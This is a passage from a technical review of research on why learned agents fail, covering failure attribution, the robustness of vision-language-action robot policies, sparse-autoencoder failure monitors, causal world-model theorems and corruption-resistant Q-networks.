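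Shefin and colleagues also used interventions to test whether the critic's estimates describe how failures really spread, since high accuracy doesn't show this. They attacked the same agent in the same way at two moments of an episode, one when the method predicted a strong, amplified effect on a given teammate and one when it predicted a weak effect. In Simple Spread, the attack with the stronger predicted effect caused the longer instability in 71 to 82 per cent of pairs. In StarCraft II, it did so in only 55 and 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

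The team's reward fell further after the first attack in 48 to 62 per cent of pairs. Shefin and colleagues conclude that reward is a poor indicator of these weaknesses. But their own detector measures the length of instability, so the method may be better at predicting when that detector will respond than at predicting how much a failure will harm the team.

Correcting an agent's action and rerunning the episode would be a more direct test. Researchers who study teams of language models define responsibility this way. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) both look for the earliest step at which correcting one action turns failure into success:

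t* = min { t : the episode fails, but succeeds if step t alone is corrected }

The agent that acted at t* is responsible. A researcher could apply this definition to a team of game-playing agents in a simulator by replaying the episode with the same seed, but would need to know the correct action at each step. Under this definition, no agent is responsible if two agents independently make fatal mistakes, because correcting either mistake leaves the other. Shefin and colleagues' method has a similar limit because it assumes that every failure starts with a single agent.

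## Robot manipulation policies and the features active when they fail

Replaying an episode with one action changed can show where the episode went wrong, but not what the network was representing at that moment. In 2026, several research teams looked for these representations inside vision-language-action policies, which control robot arms. Such a policy receives a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the arm's next movements.

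Most of these policies learn largely by imitation. Developers take a network pretrained on images and text from the internet and train it to copy recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, divides each component of a movement into 256 levels and outputs them one after another, as a language model outputs words. π0.5 has a second network, the action expert, which refines random noise into a sequence of movements.

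### A new camera angle or starting position

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. They changed one aspect of each task at a time. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for five of the policies:

| Policy | Original | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Instruction wording | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
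|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 76.5 |

Some changes turned the camera by only a few degrees, but others doubled its distance or moved it far around the scene.

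The policies seem to cope well with reworded instructions, but Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT had learned to infer the task from the scene. When they deleted the instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object. Inferring the task this way works as long as each scene always comes with the same task.

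To test whether more varied demonstrations would help, Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent under camera changes, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent under new starting poses. Too little variety in the original demonstrations therefore explains most of this policy's camera failures. Either the starting-pose failures have another cause as well, or the new trajectories didn't cover enough poses.

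Results from October 2026 are better but vary with the type of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a policy that succeeded in 96.75 per cent of ordinary LIBERO attempts and 80.03 per cent of altered ones, including 65.67 per cent under camera changes and 60.77 per cent from new starting poses. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raised success under camera changes from 80.2 to 88.4 per cent but left success from new starting poses at about 36 per cent. *ΔWAM* (2026), which combines a policy with a world model, did better from new starting poses (96.2 per cent) than under camera changes (60.9 per cent). Weakness to camera changes is therefore probably separate from weakness to new starting poses.

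### Versions tuned by reinforcement learning

RIPT-VLA is the policy in the table trained partly with reinforcement learning. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the method, which has an imitation-trained policy attempt tasks and rewards it only for completing them. This training did not make the policy any less fragile on the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark, where RIPT-VLA succeeded in 68.4 per cent of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT, the imitation-trained policy it builds on, succeeded in 69.6 per cent.

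Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, found a clearer benefit from reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of OpenVLA on 16,000 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task and another mainly by PPO. The two did about equally well under training conditions and under visual changes. The PPO version was better with unfamiliar objects, and much better when the arm or the objects started in new positions or when an object moved during the attempt. It had learned to recover from failed grasps. The imitation-trained version carried on despite errors in position, probably because the demonstrations contained no such errors. The researchers also randomised tables, objects and positions during training, which may be why reinforcement learning helped more here than with RIPT-VLA.

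Visual robustness seems to need an explicit training target. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, added two terms to PPO:

L = L_PPO + α · KL(π(o), π(o_same)) − β · min(c, KL(π(o), π(o_moved)))

KL measures how much two distributions over actions differ. In o_same, the simulator has changed the background and removed irrelevant objects, so the action should stay the same. In o_moved, the simulator has moved the target object, so the action should change. The reward for changing it is capped at c. The first term resembles the smoothing penalty that protects Atari agents, and the second discourages the policy from ignoring the image entirely. Adding the two terms to plain PPO raised average success under unfamiliar visual conditions by 9.1 percentage points for OpenVLA and 16.6 for π0.5.

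Reinforcement learning can also improve the system around a policy. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner that directs a vision-language-action policy whose weights stay fixed. This training stage added 2.2 to 7.0 points in each LIBERO-Plus category.

The studies of internal features below examined OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA without any tuning by reinforcement learning. Their methods would apply to a tuned version, but the particular features they found might not remain after tuning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the features of language models less than supervised training did and largely kept the original model's structure, which is indirect evidence that the features of robot policies could remain too. Repeating the feature analysis on OpenVLA before and after PPO would test this directly.

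### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in these networks rarely has a clear meaning, partly because a layer can store more features than it has units, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate those features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its method, MIND.

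The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f(x) = ReLU(W x + b), x̂ = b′ + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ, with αᵢ = γᵢfᵢ(x)

Each feature i has a direction uᵢ of length 1, and αᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. The positive number γᵢ only sets the scale. Training adjusts W, b, b′, γ and the directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

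The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with few features.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a list of six numbers, taken as the arm comes down towards a bowl:

| Feature | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| 2 | Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| 3 | Gripper about to close | 1.2 |
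| 4 | Bowl grasped | 0 |
| 5 | Bowl lifted | 0 |
| 6 | Arm about to move down | 0.5 |

For example, suppose the layer has only two units, b′ is zero, and the directions of features 1, 3 and 6 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6). The reconstruction is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6), or (1.2, 0.9). If the true activation is (1.3, 0.9), the squared error is 0.01.

The list also suggests that the policy may be failing because it closes the gripper too early. The gripper is about to close, but the feature for being near the bowl is off.

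In OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues applied the autoencoder to a layer with 4,096 units. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, and only 40 to 50 are active at a time.

### Giving a feature a name

To name features, MIND starts from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the present state, such as the bowl being grasped, and others the coming action, such as the arm moving up. The simulator records whether each concept is true in each frame. Researchers often name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly instead, which makes it easy to see a pattern that isn't there.

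A feature can be named after a concept if it fires at least 50 times, the concept is true in at least 90 per cent of the cases where it fires (its precision), and it fires in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the concept is true (its recall). If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. Suppose a feature fires 200 times, 190 of them when the gripper is about to close, and the gripper is about to close 1,000 times in all. The precision is 0.95 and the recall is 0.19, so the concept qualifies even though the feature misses 810 of the 1,000 closures.

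Ahmed and colleagues then tested each name on episodes they had not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, these included episodes with new starting states and episodes from a tenth task, separate from the nine used in training. Features had names that passed the test, including names for states and names for upcoming actions. No names passed for individual neurons, random directions, or an autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

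The autoencoder's advantage over single units was smaller in LingBot-VLA's action expert. On a pot-lifting task, the autoencoder's features matched 28 concepts about upcoming actions, compared with 25 for single units. For concepts about the present state, the features matched 9 and single units matched 4.

### Clamping a named feature

A feature name that holds on new episodes still shows only an association between the feature and the named motion. To test whether a feature affects the robot, Ahmed and colleagues clamped it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value throughout an attempt while OpenVLA controlled the arm. Mini and colleagues had similarly steered the maze agent by editing one channel. As controls, Ahmed and colleagues clamped other active features or added a random direction of the same size. The table shows the share of steps in which the arm's action went in the named direction,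 for six of the fourteen motion concepts. It includes three of LIBERO's suites, which are groups of tasks.

| Suite and named motion | No clamp | Named feature | Other features | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, +x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Object, up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Goal, +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
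| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For twelve of the fourteen motions, the share started between 0.00 and 0.25 and the clamp raised it to between 0.92 and 1.00, while the controls never raised it by more than 0.08. The exceptions were the two downward motions in the last rows, where several features together worked better than one.

The controls make this strong evidence that one feature is enough to move the arm in a particular direction. The experiment doesn't show that OpenVLA needs the feature for that motion, because Ahmed and colleagues didn't switch the feature off in an attempt where the arm would normally move that way. The clamp also holds the feature above its usual range.

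In the same test on π0.5, clamping the feature named for motion along +x unexpectedly reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave a share of 0.48. The name still predicted the arm's motion, which was usually along +x when the feature fired without being clamped. Features that raised the share to 1.00 when clamped had the opposite label, −x, but their precision was too low for them to be named after that direction. Clamping one of them also reduced task success from 100 per cent to zero.

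Because of this reversal, anyone who relied on the features' names to correct the robot would have pushed it the wrong way. Directions that the researchers fitted with labelled data showed the same reversal, so it isn't specific to the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues attribute it to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions but don't identify the mechanism.

### Splitting an alarm into named contributions

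MIND also monitors the named features during an attempt and raises an alarm if they depart from their usual pattern. For each feature, it records whether the feature is on, how often it was on during three recent periods of different lengths, and how often it switched on or off. A logistic model combines these numbers, z, into a score s = w · z + w₀. MIND raises the alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

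Because the score is a weighted sum, its difference from the average score s̄ of a successful frame splits exactly into parts:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Suppose the "bowl grasped" feature has a weight of −3 and is normally on in half of the recent frames, but has stayed off. It adds −3 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.5 to the alarm. If "gripper about to close" has a weight of 2 and was on in 40 per cent of recent frames instead of the usual 10, it adds 2 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.6. The missing grasp therefore contributes most to the alarm. A language model turns the largest contributions into a short written diagnosis.

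The next table compares MIND with an alarm based on the full activations. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Policy and tasks | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
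| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

An alarm restricted to named features loses little accuracy. In the simulated π0.5 tasks, it caught 99 per cent of failures and gave false alarms in 3 per cent of successes, while an alarm using the full activations caught 95 per cent and gave false alarms in 6 per cent. The results on the real robot are too uncertain to rule out chance. An operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to detect.

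Clamping shows that certain features can move the arm, but the alarm shows only that the pattern of features differs between failed and successful attempts. That difference could be a result of the failure. If the gripper misses the bowl, for example, the "bowl grasped" feature stays off because there is no grasp. The exact split does not resolve this, since it explains the alarm's score rather than the robot's behavior. The clamps on OpenVLA also covered only motions, while many of the diagnoses concern closing the gripper or grasping an object.

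Ahmed and colleagues checked the written diagnoses against the simulator's record. The diagnoses gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, while a fixed rule applied to the same features was right in 16. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the limited list of concepts.

The naming rule may also contribute. A feature might be active whenever the policy behaves as though it is holding the bowl, including many times when it isn't. Its precision would then be below 90 per cent, so it would not be named "bowl grasped". MIND is therefore poorly suited to finding features that misrepresent the world, although these could be important causes of failure.

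A causal test would return to a failed attempt just before the gripper closed too early, keep the "about to close" feature off until the gripper reached the bowl, and see whether the attempt now succeeded. Suppressing an unrelated feature would be a control. Running the test on LIBERO-Plus would also be useful, because most of MIND's test failures did not come from a new camera angle or starting pose. The simulated π0.5 failures, for example, came from moving and rotating the objects.

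### Warning before the point of no return

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested whether features of OpenVLA can predict failure while the robot can still recover. They recorded 500 attempts at ten long tasks, and 51.6 per cent of the attempts succeeded. For failed attempts, they restored earlier simulator states and let the policy continue several times from each. The point of no return is the moment after which at most about a tenth of these continuations succeed.

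A simple classifier using the features had an AUROC of 0.81 over all frames and 0.71 before the point of no return. With the full activations, it scored 0.80 and 0.65. A sensitive alarm warned in time for 88 per cent of failures, typically 190 steps ahead, but also went off in 64 per cent of successful attempts. A stricter one cut false alarms to 14 per cent but warned in time for only 33 per cent of failures.

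These results don't show that the policy represents its own coming failure. OpenVLA completed 80 per cent of attempts to put a book in a caddy but 12 per cent of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so the classifier could predict failure better than chance by recognising the task. It also read activations from the start of the network, averaged over the image, and these activations may contain little beyond what the camera shows.

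Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. The feature was active while the arm stayed almost still near its target, so it may detect that the robot is stuck rather than cause the failure. Rogers and colleagues present such patterns as candidate explanations and did not test them by intervening on the features.

### Suppressing the features of a missed grasp

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, intervened using a method they call SOUL. They studied one kind of failure, in which the gripper closes on empty air, but the arm still moves to the destination and opens the gripper there. They call this state hallucination because the robot acts as if it had grasped the object.

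The label describes only the policy's behaviour, so the network need not contain a false representation of a grasp. A policy that had memorised a sequence of movements would behave the same way, and both Fei and colleagues and Liu, Gao and colleagues saw signs of this.

Lee and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to the policy's activations for each part of the image. For each feature in each region, such as the gripper or the target object, they computed its average peak activation in failures with hallucination (H), other failures (N) and successes without hallucination (S). They then ranked the features by

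[H − (S + N)/2] + (H − N) − [S − (H + N)/2]

A feature with H at 0.9, N at 0.4 and S at 0.2 scores 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.55. Including other failures in the comparison helps exclude features that respond to failure in general. The researchers chose the five highest-scoring features to suppress and five features associated with success to strengthen.

SOUL then retrains the policy to minimise

mean of z² over the first five, in failures − λ · mean of z over the other five, in successes

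where z is a feature's activation. The autoencoder stays fixed, and training adjusts a small set of added weights in the policy. Unlike a clamp, the change is permanent and needs no monitoring while the robot works.

Averaged over simulated and real robots, the share of attempts with a hallucination fell by 21.7 percentage points and task success rose by 22.1. On average, SOUL preserved 89 per cent of earlier successes, counting both successful attempts and individual steps without a hallucination. Forty per cent of the attempts that had failed now succeeded.

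Because SOUL strengthens success features at the same time, the improvement need not come from removing the suspected cause. Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately in simulation, with OpenVLA and π0.5. The averages, in per cent of attempts, were:

| Version | Any hallucination | Success | Success without hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policies | 55.0 | 34.0 | 27.5 |
| Full SOUL | 33.5 | 56.2 | 52.2 |
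| No strengthening of success features | 36.8 | 55.2 | 48.3 |
| Simpler ranking of features to suppress | 39.9 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Features averaged over the whole image | 45.8 | 42.7 | 38.3 |

Suppression alone produced 18.2 points of the 21.5-point reduction in hallucinations and 21.2 points of the 22.2-point increase in success. Cruder ways of choosing the features worked less well.

Lee and colleagues don't report a version that only strengthens success features or one that suppresses five randomly chosen features. Without the second control, they can't rule out that part of the improvement would come from any small adjustment that pushes the network away from its activations in failed attempts. The only outside method they compare against trains the policy to make its recorded actions in failed attempts less likely. That method reduced OpenVLA's success to zero, so almost any gentler method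 would compare well with it.

SOUL goes further than MIND because it acts on a proposed cause and the failure becomes less common. But a third of attempts still contain a hallucination. The tests covered only pick-and-place tasks, and the LIBERO-Plus versions changed the lighting and background but not the camera angle or the arm's starting pose. Lee and colleagues did not search for new conditions that would bring the error back, as an adaptive attacker would.

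### Whether the features can be trusted

MIND and SOUL assume that the autoencoder describes the policy accurately, including in the unusual situations where the policy fails. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) challenges this assumption for language models. It uses the term "interpretable replacement network" for any sparse network that researchers study in place of the original computation. Besides sparse autoencoders, the term covers transcoders, which imitate one of the model's layers.

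Ladner and Althoff rephrased sentences without changing their meaning and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one, so two lists that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33. After they replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap for sparse autoencoders ranged from 0.37 in GPT-2 to 0.78 in Gemma 2. After a full paraphrase, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. In one example, a synonym changed the leading features from ones about culturing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, which could mislead someone using the features to screen dangerous requests.

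They also calculated certified bounds on the reconstruction error, much like the certificates for Atari agents. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model over a set of activations 𝓗 if

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in 𝓗

so that no coordinate is ever wrong by more than δ. In GPT-2, the bounds grew worse in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with this worst case in mind reduced its bound by about 90 per cent. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay among the most active.

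As Ladner and Althoff acknowledge, features can be unstable even when the autoencoder is accurate, because an accurate description of a fragile model should change when the model does. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word in 21 per cent of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym.

They did not test robot policies, but the concern applies to those policies too. MIND's autoencoder for OpenVLA leaves 19.5 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained on the episodes used to fit it, and 22.3 per cent on episodes from new starting states in one suite. A moved camera might increase this error much more, at the time an operator most needs the alarm. Researchers could check this by measuring the reconstruction error on LIBERO-Plus before relying on the feature names there. The clamping results are less affected, because they come from measuring how the real policy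 moves the arm and do not depend on an accurate reconstruction.

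## Whether robust agents must have a causal model of their world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that decides well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. This holds however the agent's network is built, whereas clamping a feature or editing a channel shows how one trained network works. The model becomes more accurate as the agent's decisions improve, and it is exact if they are optimal.

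### The shifts, the agent and the regret bound

The environment in the theorem is a set of variables, each with finitely many values, joined by a causal graph. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, or none, and makes a single decision. It then receives a utility U that depends on the decision and on some of the variables.

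A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f depends only on v. It might fix the value, move an object a set distance or turn "true" into "false". A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with chosen probabilities. Adding noise to a variable is an example. The theorem's distribution shifts σ are all the mixtures of local interventions on the environment, including ones that hide some of the agent's inputs.

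The agent has a policy π_σ for each shift. It knows which shift has occurred but gets no practice in the altered environment. Since detecting the shift as well would be harder, any knowledge needed here is also needed by an agent that has to work out the shift for itself. The regret bound requires, for every σ,

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | best policy under σ] − δ

Richens and Everitt add two conditions. The decision must not affect any variable that influences the utility, and no single policy can be best for every possible distribution of the variables. For almost all environments that meet these conditions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. If δ is above zero, the probabilities are approximate and the graph may lack some weak links. When δ is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it. The exceptional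 environments require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

The converse also holds. Anyone with an approximate causal model can calculate policies with low regret under these shifts.

### Working out the weather from an umbrella

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. The following example is adapted from *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a May 2025 workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan. An agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella. It earns 1 if it carries one in the rain or leaves it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. The day is dry with probability 0.7 when the wind is easterly and 0.1 when it is westerly. The agent sees neither the wind nor the weather before it chooses.

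An observer who knows the utility, but none of these probabilities, announces a shift. With probability q, something sets the wind to east, and otherwise it forces rain. The expected utilities are

leave the umbrella: 0.7q

take the umbrella: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

The two choices are equally good when q = 1/1.4 = 5/7, or about 0.71. An optimal agent takes the umbrella when q is below this value and leaves it behind when q is above it. The observer can find this flip point by announcing many values of q and watching what the agent chooses. If p is the unknown chance of a dry day under an east wind, the choices are equally good when pq = 1 − pq, so p = 1/(2q) = 0.7 at the flip point.

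More generally, suppose decision d₁ beats d₂ by Δ under the shift being studied, and d₂ beats d₁ by Δ′ under a contrasting one. The flip point is

q = Δ′ / (Δ + Δ′)

In the example, Δ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and Δ′ is 1. The observer knows Δ′ from the utility function and so can solve for Δ. Repeating the procedure gives:

| Shift being studied | Best choice | Contrasting shift | Flip point | Probability revealed |
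|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind set to east | Leave umbrella | Force rain | 5/7 | Dry with an east wind: 0.7 |
| Wind set to west | Take umbrella | Force dry weather | 5/9 | Rain with a west wind: 0.9 |
| Wind left alone | Take umbrella | Force dry weather | 5/6 | Rain overall: 0.6 |

Setting the wind changes the chance of rain, so the wind is a cause of rain. The last row can also be used to work out how often each wind blows. If w is the share of days with an east wind, then 0.7w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.4, so w is one half. The agent never sees the wind and gets no reward for knowing about it, yet its umbrella choices encode the wind's frequency and effect. The full proof works backwards in this way, from the direct causes of the utility to the causes of those causes.

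In the same example, the observer learns less if the agent's decisions are imperfect. If the agent is allowed a regret of up to 0.05, it can change its choice anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the observer then knows only that p lies between about 0.67 and 0.74. If the chance of a dry day were 0.70 under one wind and 0.72 under the other, the observer might not be able to tell from the agent's choices that the wind matters. Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and measured how the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities depended on the allowed regret.

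### Decisions that change the environment

The original theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as whether to carry an umbrella given the weather. It therefore excludes most reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions change its environment, as moves do in a game. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and the workshop paper *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves an extension. "Mediation" means that a decision affects the utility through the environment. In the paper's example, an agent turns on a sprinkler to keep the grass wet, and its utility depends on whether the grass is wet and whether the agent used water.

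The workshop version requires the agent to be exactly optimal under every shift. The observer must also know which variables exist and how the decision affects the variables it acts on directly. For the sprinkler, the observer would have to know how sprinkling and rain wet the grass, but could recover how the month affects rain. The work grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations of values.

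For tasks with many steps, Ceriscioli and Mohan consider two consecutive time steps and treat the earlier action as part of the environment, so the observer doesn't need to know how an action affects the next step. But the construction keeps only the reward at the later step, so it requires the agent to choose actions that do well on that immediate reward. A Pong agent, by contrast, moves its paddle for a point that it may win many frames later.

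### What the theorem implies about a failure

None of the game-playing or robot policies described so far comes close to meeting the regret bound. CoinRun agents fail when the coin moves, and many Pong agents fail when the opponent's paddle stops. The theorem also implies that if a policy does not encode an accurate causal model, some shift must make it do badly. But the theorem does not identify that shift or show that it will ever occur in practice.

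Failure under a shift is weaker evidence that a policy lacks a causal model than success is that it has one. A policy that fails may lack causal knowledge, but it may also have that knowledge and plan badly, or pursue a goal other than the fixed utility the theorem uses to measure regret. An agent with a perfect model of CoinRun whose goal was to reach the end of the level would still have high regret when scored on coins.

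Richens and Everitt conclude, more strongly, that no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts unless its training data and built-in assumptions together determine the causal structure. Training on ordinary Pong provides little evidence about whether to follow the ball or the opponent's paddle, so a learner may happen to use the right cue, but the data don't guarantee it.

### General agents contain world models

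Many agents face new goals in the same environment rather than a new environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for these agents. The theorem assumes a finite Markov decision process without a fixed reward, in which the agent observes the whole state and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

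Its choices then reveal P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for goals with 51 steps and 0.03 for goals with 501. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it meets the bound for long enough goals.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot will try a door ten times, and the door opens with probability 0.7 on each try. Before the first try, the robot must commit to one of two targets, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. When k is 6, a good agent picks "more than 6", which has a probability of about 0.65. When k is 7, it picks "at most 7". This switch shows that the door opens on roughly seven tries in ten, and more tries give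 a finer estimate.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only goals they can reach with their next action. Such agents need not have learned the transition probabilities, and nobody can recover any part of those probabilities from the agents' choices.

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which broke the assumed bound, but the recovered model still had a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act at random. Randomised agents must also have learned a representation of their environment, but the model an observer can recover from them is less accurate.

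An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Richens and colleagues consider two variables, X and Y, that change at the same time, with X affecting Y. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. It doesn't need to know whether X affects Y or Y affects X. The direction of the effect matters only when an outside intervention sets one of the variables. An agent could therefore have an excellent model of ordinary Pong and still not know what would happen if the opponent's paddle were held still.

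### Why the theorems cannot locate a fault

Both theorems recover the model from the agent's choices, not its activations or weights, so two networks that always make the same choices yield the same model even if they work quite differently inside. For the umbrella agent, a table of the three flip points, 5/7, 5/9 and 5/6, contains the same information as the probabilities of wind and rain. But no entry in the table represents the wind, so a researcher would have no wind variable to clamp.

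Richens and Everitt express this by calling the policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem does not show that the agent uses its model, for example to plan. Their algorithm recovers how the environment actually works, within the error bound, which may differ from what the agent represents. It may also miss knowledge that an agent has but fails to act on, which a probe might find.

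The theorems therefore do little to explain why KataGo misjudges rings or a robot misses a grasp. An agent that fails badly enough exceeds the regret bound, so the guarantee no longer applies to it. A researcher still has to intervene inside the network to find the part responsible, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the Sokoban network's path channels.

### Why small perturbations are a different test

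In the state-adversarial decision process, an attacker changes what the agent sees by at most ε and leaves the true state alone. The causal theorem covers some changes to observations, such as a fixed sensor error or added random noise, but only if they are local interventions, meaning the change to one variable can't depend on the others. An attacker that uses the whole state to choose the most damaging observation falls outside this class, and it doesn't tell the agent what it changed.

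The changes also differ in size, since local interventions can set a variable to any value, while a perturbation budget keeps the observation close to the true one. The maze agent, for example, turned according to the floor instead of the pill. Smoothing could make it ignore every pixel change below 1/255, but it would still follow the floor, because swapping grass for sand is a far larger change. Robustness within a small budget is therefore no evidence that a policy has learned what causes its reward. Conversely, a policy might represent the causes correctly in its later layers and still fail because a faint perturbation corrupts the features it extracts from the image.

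### Learning to detect corrupted input

The theorems concern what robust agents must have learned, not how to train them. Researchers have also tried building causal structure into the network or the training data. Yang, Hung and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference*, started from a causal diagram of corrupted input. At each step, the agent receives

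x′ = i · I(x) + (1 − i) · x

where x is the true observation, I(x) is a corrupted version and i is 1 if corruption occurs and 0 otherwise. The corruption may be random noise, a gradient-sign attack, a blank screen or a repeat of the previous frame. In the diagram, the true state and the corruption labels are hidden common causes of what the agent sees and of how much its actions are worth.

Their causal inference Q-network (CIQ) compresses each observation into a latent state, from which it estimates whether the input is corrupted. It then passes the recent latent states and estimates to one of two output networks, one for corrupted input and one for clean. During training, the simulator supplies the true label i, which selects the output network and trains the corruption detector. After training, CIQ uses its own estimate to select the output network.

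Yang and colleagues tested the agents on landing a spacecraft, collecting bananas in a 3D world, and balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) from either sensor readings or images. CIQ did better than an ordinary DQN and four other methods under all four kinds of corruption. One of the other methods gave a DQN the estimated label as an extra input. It did well in some environments and badly in others, so a corruption detector alone doesn't explain CIQ's advantage.

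In Cartpole with sensor readings, Yang and colleagues measured how often each agent took the action it would have taken on clean input:

| Corruption | Chance per step | DQN | CIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10% | 82.1% | 99.6% |
| Random noise | 30% | 69.7% | 98.1% |
| Gradient-sign attack | 10% | 62.2% | 99.5% |
| Gradient-sign attack | 20% | 9.7% | 98.5% |
| Gradient-sign attack | 30% | 1.2% | 98.1% |

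The lowest DQN figures are puzzling. Cartpole has only two actions, so even a random choice would match about half the time, and at least 70 per cent of the frames were clean.

They also estimated the smallest perturbation that could change the agent's preferred action. For each alternative action, they divided the gap between its value and the best action's value by the fastest rate at which a perturbation could close that gap. A gap of 0.5 that can close at a rate of 2 gives a margin of 0.25. With a 30 per cent chance of attack, the average margin was 0.230 for CIQ and 0.052 for the DQN.

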